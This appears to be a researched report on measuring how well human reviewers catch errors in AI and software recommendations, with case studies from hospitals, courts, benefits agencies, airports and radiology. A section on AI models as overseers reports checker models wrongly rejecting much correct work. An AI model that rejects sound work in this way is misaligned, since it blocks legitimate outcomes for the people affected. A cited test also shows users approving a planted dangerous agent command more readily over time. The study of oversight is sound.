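A reviewer should override only if the evidence in the file is at least β* times as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. When both kinds of mistake matter equally, the second bracket equals one, so β* is 4 for an AI error rate of 20%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. As software improves, good reviewers should therefore demand stronger evidence before they override it, and the override rate should fall faster than the error rate. If leaving a wrongful refusal in place does four times as much damage as overturning a correct one, β* at a 20% error rate drops from 4 to 1.

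*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people take advice from AI and reaches a compatible conclusion. A general tendency to accept the advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when the person is more accurate. The paper gives this tendency a negative criterion c, but in the formula above a reviewer who rarely objects has a positive c. An organisation that reports a criterion should therefore say whether a positive or negative value indicates a tendency to accept.

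The design of a system can also change people's criterion, which is how much evidence they require, without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement with the AI, the figures that most evaluations report, do not show whether this has happened. It reports that hypothesis-driven systems, which help people weigh possible answers instead of recommending one, leave the criterion close to where it is without AI.

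Sensitivity depends on the information reviewers see as well as on the reviewers themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the people overseeing a system have access to the relevant cues from whether they can detect them. If the agency's screen shows the recommendation but not the applicant's payslips, even an expert caseworker will struggle to find a misread income figure. Showing caseworkers the payslips might raise the agency's catch rate much more than training, which would have little effect.

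### Evidence from medication alerts

The largest body of research on overrides comes from hospitals. Most of it concerns prescribing software that applies fixed rules, like the Seoul system described earlier, and many of the studies are more than a decade old. They are still useful because researchers used patients' records to judge whether doctors were right to override.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that researchers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. An override is appropriate if the doctor was right to go ahead despite the alert, so this share is roughly the override precision.

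One included study of outpatients found almost equal override rates for two types of alert with very different results. The last column is derived from the other two.

| Alert type | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | About 62 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | About 686 |

The kidney alerts were usually right, but doctors were ignoring them. Switching off the allergy alerts would mostly remove needless interruptions. A hospital that saw only the override rates might conclude that doctors found both types of alert equally unhelpful, and switch both off.

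The figures cover only overridden alerts, but they give a minimum for the false-override rate. Doctors accepted about 220 of every 1,000 kidney alerts. Even if all of those were correct, doctors overrode 686 of 906 correct alerts, or 76%. If some of the accepted alerts were wrong, the percentage was higher. For allergy alerts, the same calculation gives a minimum of 22%.

Doctors' most common reasons for overriding included "will monitor", but Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed they had monitored the patient first. If some did not follow through, the published shares of "appropriate" overrides overstate how often overriding was safe.

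An alert can also follow the software's rules and still be wrong for the patient. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) assessed separately whether alerts at two Saudi hospitals followed the rules and whether doctors were right to override them. All 40 egg-allergy alerts in their sample followed the rules, but doctors were right to override 38 of them. The error rate for these alerts was therefore zero when judged against the rules and at least 95% when judged against patients' needs. An organisation needs to decide whether its reference decision tests the software against its rules or against the needs of the person affected.

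Doctors at the Saudi hospitals overrode 95.2% of more than 4.4 million alerts. Two pharmacists assessed 307 of the overrides and judged 79.5% appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicate-drug warnings made up about 80% of all alerts. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the share judged appropriate to about 87%. The pharmacists judged 62.2% of drug-allergy overrides appropriate, one of the lowest shares for any alert type, compared with 92% in the American outpatient study. A hospital cannot safely assume that its override precision matches another hospital's, even for the same type of alert.

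### Do bad overrides cause harm?

Five of the studies in the review by Poly and colleagues also looked for adverse drug events (injuries from medication). In one study of intensive care units, researchers found 16.5 possible or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with intensive care stays 2.25 days longer, although an observational study cannot establish that the overrides caused the longer stays.

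A second intensive care study, *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018), examined warnings about high doses at a Boston hospital. Doctors overrode 93.0% of the warnings, and the researchers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate. They reported 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. This suggests almost four times the risk, but the comparison is uncertain because the counts behind it are small.

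| | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 1,259 | 159 |
| Overrides after which the patient received the drug | 791 | 20 |
| Adverse events | 10 | 1 |
| Events per 100 overrides where the patient received the drug | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Events per 100 overrides of all kinds | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The higher rate is based on one patient. The paper describes the difference as statistically significant, but if the two kinds of override were equally dangerous, at least one of the 11 events would fall among those 20 cases by chance about 24% of the time. Dividing by all overrides instead reverses which kind has the higher rate.

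Patients received the drug after only 13% of the inappropriate overrides, compared with 63% of the appropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other doctors may have noticed the mistakes in time. An inappropriate override is therefore more likely to cause harm where nobody checks the reviewer's decision. At the benefits agency, a wrongful refusal takes effect as soon as the caseworker confirms it.

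### Judges who override a risk score

Evidence on software that learns from data is thinner, but one study of courts is unusually detailed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges used a risk tool, a simple points system based on statistical patterns in past cases. It predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

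Scoring these overrides is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so that different judges saw similar defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the court released everyone below that score. They repeated this for many scores and compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. On this measure, a judge would not look less accurate just for preferring to release more people than the tool's designers did.

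By this estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done alone, and the other 10% did better. Judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The estimate also found that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, though this figure is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The general result held when the researchers changed the method of extrapolation and the definition of misconduct.

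Most of the court therefore resembled version C, and ranking judges by override rate would not have identified the exceptions. Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between judges' override rates and their performance, although with 62 judges they could have missed a modest one. The better judges seemed to make better use of information the tool did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

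The weaker judges also had poor reasons for becoming more willing to override the tool. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other defendants whom the tool rated as low risk. Misconduct rates did not detectably change. A court that tracked overrides would have seen them rise with no detectable gain in accuracy.

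*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites several other studies that found frequent overrides. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a randomised trial of another pretrial risk tool, in which the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. When they disagreed, the tool tended to be harsher than the judge. The override rate alone cannot show whether the judge's leniency led to better outcomes.

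### When AI checks the staff

The same arithmetic applies when AI checks people's work for mistakes and a reviewer decides whether each warning is right. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates such a system for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total.

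In the simulation, AI reads the case file after a caseworker has calculated the benefit and flags possible errors. An experienced reviewer then confirms or dismisses each flag before the state pays. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. He applied these assumptions to federal audit data on actual payment errors from 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above the 6% threshold. He also simulated a combined approach, in which staff check the flags first and then search unflagged cases in order of a statistical risk score.

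Dismissing a flag counts as an override. We can calculate the override rate from the identity if we assume that reviewers dismiss every false flag, and that whenever they fail to correct a real error, they have wrongly dismissed a correct flag. If 20% of flags are false (e = 20%), and reviewers dismiss all of those (h = 100%) and 20% of the correct flags (f = 20%), they dismiss 36% of all flags. The table adds this calculation to the published results for three levels of reviewer performance.

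| Share of real flagged errors that reviewers correct | Share of flags dismissed | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, AI flags only | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, combined approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 17 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| 80% | 36% | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 100% | 20% | 21 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

The AI is equally accurate in all three rows. Chohlas-Wood also varied the share of errors that the AI flags from 60% to 100%, with reviewers held at 80%, and the flags-only approach again reached 17, 19 and 21 jurisdictions. This match is expected because a correction requires both steps, and 60% of 80% is the same as 80% of 60%, or 48%. A state could therefore gain about as much from better reviewers as from better software.

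Reviewer mistakes hurt the combined approach slightly more than missed flags do, because staff never search a flagged case again after dealing with its flags. With reviewers at 60%, the approach reaches 24 jurisdictions, one fewer than a method that uses risk scores and no AI flags. Its cost advantage is more robust, since it remained cheaper than risk scores alone in most jurisdictions where both met the target, whichever assumption Chohlas-Wood changed.

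All of these percentages are assumptions, and it is not yet known whether AI can find SNAP errors this reliably. Chohlas-Wood recommends comparing AI flags with independent human assessments, then running pilots that measure how accurately reviewers resolve the flags. A state that skipped these tests and only logged dismissals might see a 36% override rate and conclude that more than a third of the flags were false. If it then made the AI flag fewer cases, it could miss real errors while its reviewers kept dismissing one correct flag in five.

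## Measuring reviewer accuracy

An override log doesn't contain the AI error rate, the catch rate or the false-override rate, so an organisation has to measure them separately. This is becoming a legal concern in the EU, because Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess such a requirement. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the benefits agency employs caseworkers and gives them an override button, but needs an audit or an experiment to find out whether the caseworkers notice wrong recommendations.

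| Method | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second review of a random sample | AI error rate, catch rate, false-override rate | Slow, and the second reviewers can be wrong |
| Agreement between reviewers | How consistent reviewers are | People can agree and all be wrong |
| Seeded cases | Catch rate and false-override rate for the kinds of case in the test | Staff may recognise the cases or become more alert because of them |
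| Decisions made without the AI | How accurate people are alone, and how the AI changes their decisions | Takes extra staff time, often under artificial conditions |
| Follow-up of outcomes | How decisions turned out | Results arrive late, and often for only one of the two choices |

### An audit with two samples

The most direct method is to have someone else decide a sample of cases again. The agency draws one random sample from the recommendations that staff accepted and another from those they overrode. It removes the AI's recommendation and the caseworker's decision from each file, along with any documents that arrived later. Senior caseworkers then decide the cases, and the agency compares their decisions with the AI's recommendations.

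Version B of the agency has poor software and reviewers who miss most of its errors. Its managers know only that staff accepted 9,500 recommendations and overrode 500. They audit 300 cases.

| | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations in the month | 9,500 | 500 |
| Cases audited | 200 | 100 |
| Audited cases where the AI was wrong | 34 (17%) | 80 (80%) |
| Estimated AI errors in the month | 1,615 | 400 |

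The AI made an estimated 2,015 errors, an error rate of about 20%. Staff caught 400 of them, so the catch rate is also about 20%. The other 100 overrides reversed correct recommendations, which gives a false-override rate of about 1.25%.

The agency must scale up each sample before adding them together, because overrides make up a third of the audit but only a twentieth of the month's work. Pooling the 300 audited cases, which contain 114 AI errors, would give an error rate of 38% that overweights overrides.

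Checking all 500 overrides but no acceptances could not have produced these results, because all the missed errors are among the acceptances. The number of missed errors could still have been anywhere from 0 to 9,500, and the catch rate anywhere from 100% down to 4%.

The audit is precise enough to establish that staff miss most errors. It found 34 errors in 200 acceptances, which gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 23%, or roughly 1,180 to 2,170 missed errors in the month. If we treat the count of 400 caught errors as exact, the catch rate is between about 16% and 25%.

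The same audit would estimate the original agency's catch rate much less precisely. Its staff miss only 200 errors among 9,500 acceptances, so a sample of 200 would contain about four. With four errors in the sample, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 84%. An agency with good results therefore needs a larger sample of accepted cases to demonstrate them.

Reference decisions take a lot of time to produce. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, needed them for 188 debt cases in Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued, made when the other side doesn't respond. Three trained law students assessed each case independently, each taking an average of 14.1 minutes. At that rate, the benefits agency's audit of 300 cases would take more than 210 hours.

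### When the reference decision is wrong

Senior caseworkers make mistakes too, and their mistakes distort the audit more as the software improves. Suppose the panel gets 2% of cases wrong, independently of the AI. If the AI's true error rate is 20%, the audit will show about 21%. If the true rate is 1%, the audit will show about 3%, and two-thirds of the apparent AI errors will be the panel's own. The audit will also miss any error that the panel shares with the software, for instance because both use last year's income limits.

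Having two people decide the same cases independently gives some idea of how dependable their decisions are. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this can be misleading when most cases have the same answer. If two caseworkers each override 5% of recommendations at random, they will agree on 90.5% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

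Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two caseworkers agreed on 95% of cases, their kappa would be only about 0.47, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

The law students in the Los Angeles study checked whether each case met seven legal requirements. They agreed on 92% of cases about whether evidence supported the claimed balance of the debt, but kappa for that requirement was only 0.50. Worledge and colleagues could calculate kappa for five of the requirements, and it ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. For the other two, the students found every case valid, so there was no variation to measure. The researchers thought agreement could be better, so they collected a third assessment of every case and used the majority answer as the reference decision.

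The benefits agency could do the same. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with serious effects, and that organisations have a documented way to break ties. The agency should keep a record of the cases that needed a tie-break, since the rules may be unclear in those cases. It shouldn't treat high agreement as evidence of accuracy, because two caseworkers who accept every recommendation agree 100% of the time.

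### Placing known errors in the queue

The agency might create a seeded case by taking an application that a panel has already decided, changing the applicant's identity, attaching a wrong recommendation and placing the file in the ordinary queue. It then records whether the caseworker overrides the recommendation, but prevents the decision from taking effect. Some seeded cases must have correct recommendations, because otherwise a caseworker who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

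If staff catch 80 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is roughly 71% to 87%. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the seeded errors were easier to spot than the software's real ones.

The anomaly injections in the EDPS checklist and the mystery shopping in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft are tests of this kind. The EDPS adds that injections must not impair operators' performance or affect the public. The ICO also lists mystery shopping, but only as an option to consider. None of the three specifies how many test cases to use or what score is good enough.

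Airports have much more experience with such tests. At many of them, X-ray machines occasionally project a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the image of a passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years.

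The researchers repeatedly split each officer's tests into two halves and checked whether officers who did well on one half also did well on the other. This gave a reliability score, the share of the variation in officers' results that reflects real differences between them. About 100 tests per officer produced a reliability of 0.7, provided the tests were hard enough that officers missed more than 10% of the images on average. Buser and colleagues consider this enough to compare groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 tests per officer, depending on the period.

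These numbers would be hard for an office to reach. The airport aimed to project a threat onto 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a caseworker who handles 500 files a month would see 14 or 15 seeded cases a month and need 11 months to reach 159. The required number also depends on how much caseworkers differ from one another, so the agency cannot just copy the airport's figure. It would usually do better to report a catch rate for the whole team.

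The airport needed more tests per officer over time. Average scores rose until many officers were near the maximum, and the results no longer separated the best officers from the good ones. Officers may have become more skilled or grown familiar with the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

Officers with better scores on projected images were also better at finding real threats. In almost 1,200 covert tests, the airport sent people through security with actual prohibited items, and officers found 79% of them. The odds of finding the real item rose by almost half for each standard deviation in the officer's score. But officers detected projected images at a higher rate than real items, so an officer who spots 90% of the projections will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats. Seeded tests therefore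 seem more reliable for comparing people or periods than for estimating an exact catch rate.

This limits a tempting shortcut. Rearranging the equation for the override rate gives the AI error rate from a seeded test and the override log, without a panel:

e = (O − f) ÷ (h − f)

For version B, the formula gives the correct AI error rate of 20% from an override rate of 5%, a catch rate of 20% and a false-override rate of 1.25%. If staff instead catch 40% of seeded errors because these are easier than real ones, the formula gives an AI error rate of less than 10%, and both the staff and the software look better than they are.

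The airport study had no usable data on false alarms. The system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that officers stopped, including many stopped for other reasons, such as oversized liquids. A high score could therefore come from spotting threats well or from pressing the button often. The benefits agency can avoid this problem by including seeded cases with correct recommendations.

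### Can staff tell which cases are tests?

Some airport security officers say they have spotted test images because the images looked artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) investigated how much this matters. The researchers used 600 test images from a European airport, each with and without the projected threat, and had 83 officers search a selection of them. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray.

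Threats at odd angles were easier to find. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Threats that appeared to pass through solid objects were no easier to find than others. The overall effect is small, although it comes from a simulation in which the officers knew they were in a study. Flaws were much more common in images of loose items in trays (about 45%) than in images of bags (about 7%), so airports could avoid many of them by choosing where to project the threat.

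Staff might recognise a seeded benefits file by an out-of-sequence reference number or a payslip from an employer nobody has heard of. Test cases should be harder to recognise if they reproduce actual software errors in files from real past applicants. The agency could also ask staff afterwards whether they noticed any test cases, and compare the catch rates of those who did and those who didn't.

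### Rare errors are easier to miss

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%. A test with many errors can therefore make a reviewer seem more accurate than they would be when errors are rare.

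Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied the effect in practising radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of all mammograms showed cancer. The files carried fictitious names and numbers, and the radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to submit an abnormal report. None reported recognising a test case before that. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing they were in a study.

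| | Normal work (about 1% with cancer) | Test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers that colleagues had missed in normal work. Applying the signal detection formulas to the percentages gives a criterion of about 0.16 in normal work and −0.28 in the test session. The radiologists therefore seem to have required less evidence to report a problem when cancer was common. Sensitivity was also somewhat higher in the test session, at 1.8 compared with 1.4. These figures are rough because they combine different radiologists and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

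The two settings differed in how common cancer was, and also in that no patient's treatment depended on the test session. Evans and colleagues argue that this second difference would, if anything, have made radiologists less motivated in the test session, yet they did better there. A hospital that relied on the test session would have estimated its miss rate at 12%, less than half the rate in normal work.

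This research concerns people searching images, and the effect may be weaker or stronger for caseworkers reading files. If it carries over, staff will tend to catch a smaller share of errors as the software makes fewer of them. The agency should therefore measure the catch rate again after any major improvement to the software.

It should also keep the number of seeded errors small compared with the number of real ones. Adding 100 wrong recommendations to the original agency's 10,000 raises the share of errors from 6% to about 7%. At an agency whose software is wrong only 1% of the time, the same 100 would nearly double the share, so spreading them over several months would be better.

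Seeded cases can also change the performance they are supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and told students afterwards where it was. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no false alarms. When the researchers used two different targets, the benefit depended on how often each appeared in the extra displays.

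If the benefits agency seeds only misread rent figures, its staff may get better at spotting those without getting better at noticing that a child has been left out. Its seeded catch rate would then overstate how well they catch errors in general. Extra practice may also make people too suspicious. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier group of researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

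### Testing staff without discouraging them

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring may make reviewers less willing to disagree with the AI. Its draft recommends that organisations authorise assessors to go against the algorithm and not punish them for mistakes, while still checking the quality of their work. Airports are often stricter. Buser and colleagues note that EU rules require extra training for officers whose detection scores fall below a threshold, and that some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores.

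Penalties may do less damage at an airport, where the score counts only missed threats and officers can protect themselves by stopping more bags. But a caseworker whose manager questions every override can avoid trouble by accepting everything. The agency should therefore examine wrong acceptances as closely as wrong overrides, and tell staff in advance that the queue will contain test cases. Reporting results by team would also help, and individuals will rarely take enough tests to be judged fairly on their own results.

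### Comparing decisions with and without the AI

None of the methods so far shows what staff would have decided without a recommendation. The EDPS and the Dutch draft both propose regularly giving reviewers decisions to make without the system. The agency could hide the recommendation for a random 2% of files and compare the results with those for the other 98%.

An agency could also ask caseworkers to record a provisional decision before they see the AI's recommendation. Suppose they do this for 200 files and the AI is wrong in 40. If caseworkers initially decide 30 of those 40 correctly but keep the right answer in only 12, they have changed 18 correct decisions to wrong ones after seeing the recommendation. This measures automation bias directly. However, it takes longer than normal review, and writing down an answer may make caseworkers more reluctant to change it than they would be in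 ordinary work.

Worledge and colleagues provide a good model for a larger experiment. Their AI system reads the filings in a debt case, recommends whether to find each legal requirement satisfied, and cites passages that the user can check. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the AI. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes per case. The researchers compared the two groups' reviews of the same cases, so differences in case difficulty could not explain the results.

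Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. The researchers also scored the AI's own recommendations, so they could compare the students' accuracy with the AI's, which many evaluations don't do. The last row below averages the published figures for all seven requirements.

| Legal requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 88% | 87% |
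| Balance of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| **Average of all seven** | **88%** | **94%** | **93%** |

The students' review helped the AI much less than the AI helped them. It added about one percentage point to the AI's accuracy, which was not a statistically significant difference. The AI alone was slightly better at judging whether the request matched the complaint. An organisation that only compares people with AI to people without it could show that the software is useful and still not know whether the human review is useful.

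The kinds of mistake students made also changed greatly with the AI, but overall accuracy didn't show this. Only 18 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a request that didn't match the complaint. Students without the AI rejected 61% of these, and students with it rejected 94%. Overall accuracy on this requirement hardly changed, because such requests were rare and students with the AI wrongly rejected slightly more of the others. The 94% is uncertain because it is based on so few reviews, but approving a mismatched request is the mistake that would leave someone with an inflated debt.

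The experiment may not predict what would happen in court. The students were new to the work, and they had an explicit checklist and more time than court staff usually do. They were also much more willing than the court to reject requests. Even without the AI, they rejected 73% of those with major defects, whereas the court rejected none of the 92 requests in one sample, including six with major defects. The AI might therefore help court staff more than it helped the students, or the staff might ignore it. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court to find out.

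### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

Checking decisions against later outcomes avoids the need for a panel, but the decision often determines which outcomes can be observed. A lender, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The bail study had the same problem and used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to address it.

Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing 300 applicants. Staff override 60 of these refusals, and 51 of the 60 borrowers repay. Most of the overrides were therefore right, but the lender can't tell how many wrongful refusals staff missed, because it never learns whether the other 240 applicants would have repaid. The share of wrongful refusals that staff caught could be anywhere from 18% (51 of 291), if all 240 would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. The lender can't assume that the 240 would have repaid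 as often as the 60, because staff presumably approved the applicants who looked most reliable.

The lender could find out by lending to a random sample of the 240 people it would otherwise refuse. If it lends to 40 of them and 24 repay, that suggests about 144 of the 240 would have repaid, which puts the catch rate for wrongful refusals at about 26%. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 22% to 32%, and the lender has made 16 bad loans. Such experiments would be unacceptable in many other settings, since a court, for example, cannot release dangerous defendants at random to test its software.

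The benefits agency is in a better position, because much of what it needs to know doesn't depend on its own decision. An applicant's income last month was the same whether the agency approved or refused the claim. If the agency can lawfully obtain tax records, it can check the income figures for both approved and refused applicants several months later. Tax records won't settle whether two people were living as a couple or whether an illness prevented someone from working, so the agency will still need a panel for those cases.

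A bad outcome also doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. A borrower may default after losing a job, which even a careful reviewer could not have predicted. A single outcome is therefore poor evidence against a reviewer. Over many cases, such bad luck should affect reviewers about equally if they handle similar applicants.

### When the reviewer is an AI model

Some organisations have one AI model check another's work. They can measure the checking model's performance with planted errors, using the same two rates as for people. *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the hit rate (catch rate) and the false-alarm rate (false-override rate) separately, because a single accuracy score can hide the fact that a model rejects too much good work.

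In one of their test conditions, five models had a combined hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. Half of the test items contained an error, so the models' combined accuracy was 80%. If a checker with the same rates reviewed the original agency's 10,000 recommendations, of which 600 are wrong, it would correctly reject 594 and wrongly reject about 3,670. Its accuracy would drop to 63%, although it would be no worse at telling right from wrong.

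Chen and colleagues also recorded whether a model that rejected a wrong output named the actual error, which it did 98% of the time. The benefits agency could check its caseworkers' reasons in the same way. If the software wrongly refuses an applicant because it misread the rent, and a caseworker overrides the refusal because they think the address is wrong, the caseworker has helped the applicant only by luck.

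## Changes in workload, authority and case mix that move the override rate

An override rate can change even when reviewers' ability to recognise errors has not. Reviewers may have less time for each file, a manager who dislikes overrides, harder cases or new software. An organisation should check for these causes before it praises or retrains them.

### Time for each case

Suppose five caseworkers review all of the benefits agency's recommendations, each working six hours a day on this for 20 days a month. Together they have 600 hours a month, or 3.6 minutes per case if there are 10,000 recommendations. If the volume rises to 40,000 and the agency hires nobody, they have 54 seconds per case.

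The caseworkers might spend 54 seconds skimming each file, or they might read 10,000 files properly and confirm the other 30,000 unopened. If they choose the files at random and override 5% of those they read, they still make 500 overrides a month, but the override rate drops to 1.25%. A falling rate with a constant number of overrides is therefore a hint that staff have reached the limit of what they can read. In practice, they may not choose at random and could neglect one type of recommendation, like the hiring managers who only glanced at low-scoring candidates.

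The agency should report the minutes available per case alongside the override rate. If its software records how long each file stays open, it should also report how those times vary, because the average is the same 54 seconds whether staff skim every file or ignore three in four. These logs are more reliable for detecting files that staff neglected than for confirming that they reviewed a file carefully, since a caseworker can leave a file open without reading it.

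*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City between 2010 and 2013. Their software displayed almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as overdue vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers compared clinicians above and below the median on several measures of their work.

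| Measure | Reminders accepted by clinicians below the median | Reminders accepted by clinicians above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per year | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year | 25.4% | 17.0% |

After adjusting for other differences, Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept about 14% at four.

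The researchers found no effect of workload itself, but they measured workload by patients and visits per year. A clinician with twice as many visits may have worked twice as many days, and the data didn't cover time pressure. The study therefore doesn't show that 54 seconds per case is as good as 3.6 minutes. But it gives organisations a reason to track how many warnings a reviewer sees per case and how many are repeats. Removing irrelevant warnings may reduce overrides. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed them.

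They could not check whether clinicians were right to ignore the alerts, but a test by the AI company Anthropic had a known right answer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, which used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and can ask the user's permission before it acts. In each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

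Fatigue or habit could explain this, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing manual approval. Still, the result suggests that organisations should look at when in a working session reviewers override.

The benefits agency could compare the same caseworkers' override rates at the start and end of a shift, or on quiet and busy days. If its software assigns files at random and the override rate falls from 6% in the first hour to 3% in the last, easier files are unlikely to explain the drop. Caseworkers might be missing errors late in the shift or raising needless objections early on, and the agency would need seeded cases at both times to find out.

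### Authority and the fear of having to explain

The profiling tool mentioned earlier, used by Poland's public employment services, sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined the help they could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) cites ministry data showing that counsellors changed the result in only 0.58% of cases. Almost half of the counsellors had changed a result at least once, which shows that many knew they could.

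Counsellors had to type a justification to change a profile, and the software reminded them that it recorded every change. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Counsellors also had little time to fill in the 16 questions. The average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took no more than four minutes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the government's decision to scrap the system, gives lack of time as the main reason for the low override rate, followed by fear of repercussions. The 0.58% rate alone does not show how much each contributed.

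The low rate also concealed how much staff influenced the results. Counsellors asked open questions and chose the closest answer from a list that the applicant could not see. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor recorded a homeless person's problem as "too much competition" if the main difficulty was having no address, and as poor job-search skills if the main difficulty was personal hygiene. These choices affected the score before the software produced a result, so none counted as an override. In a later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe staff working around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

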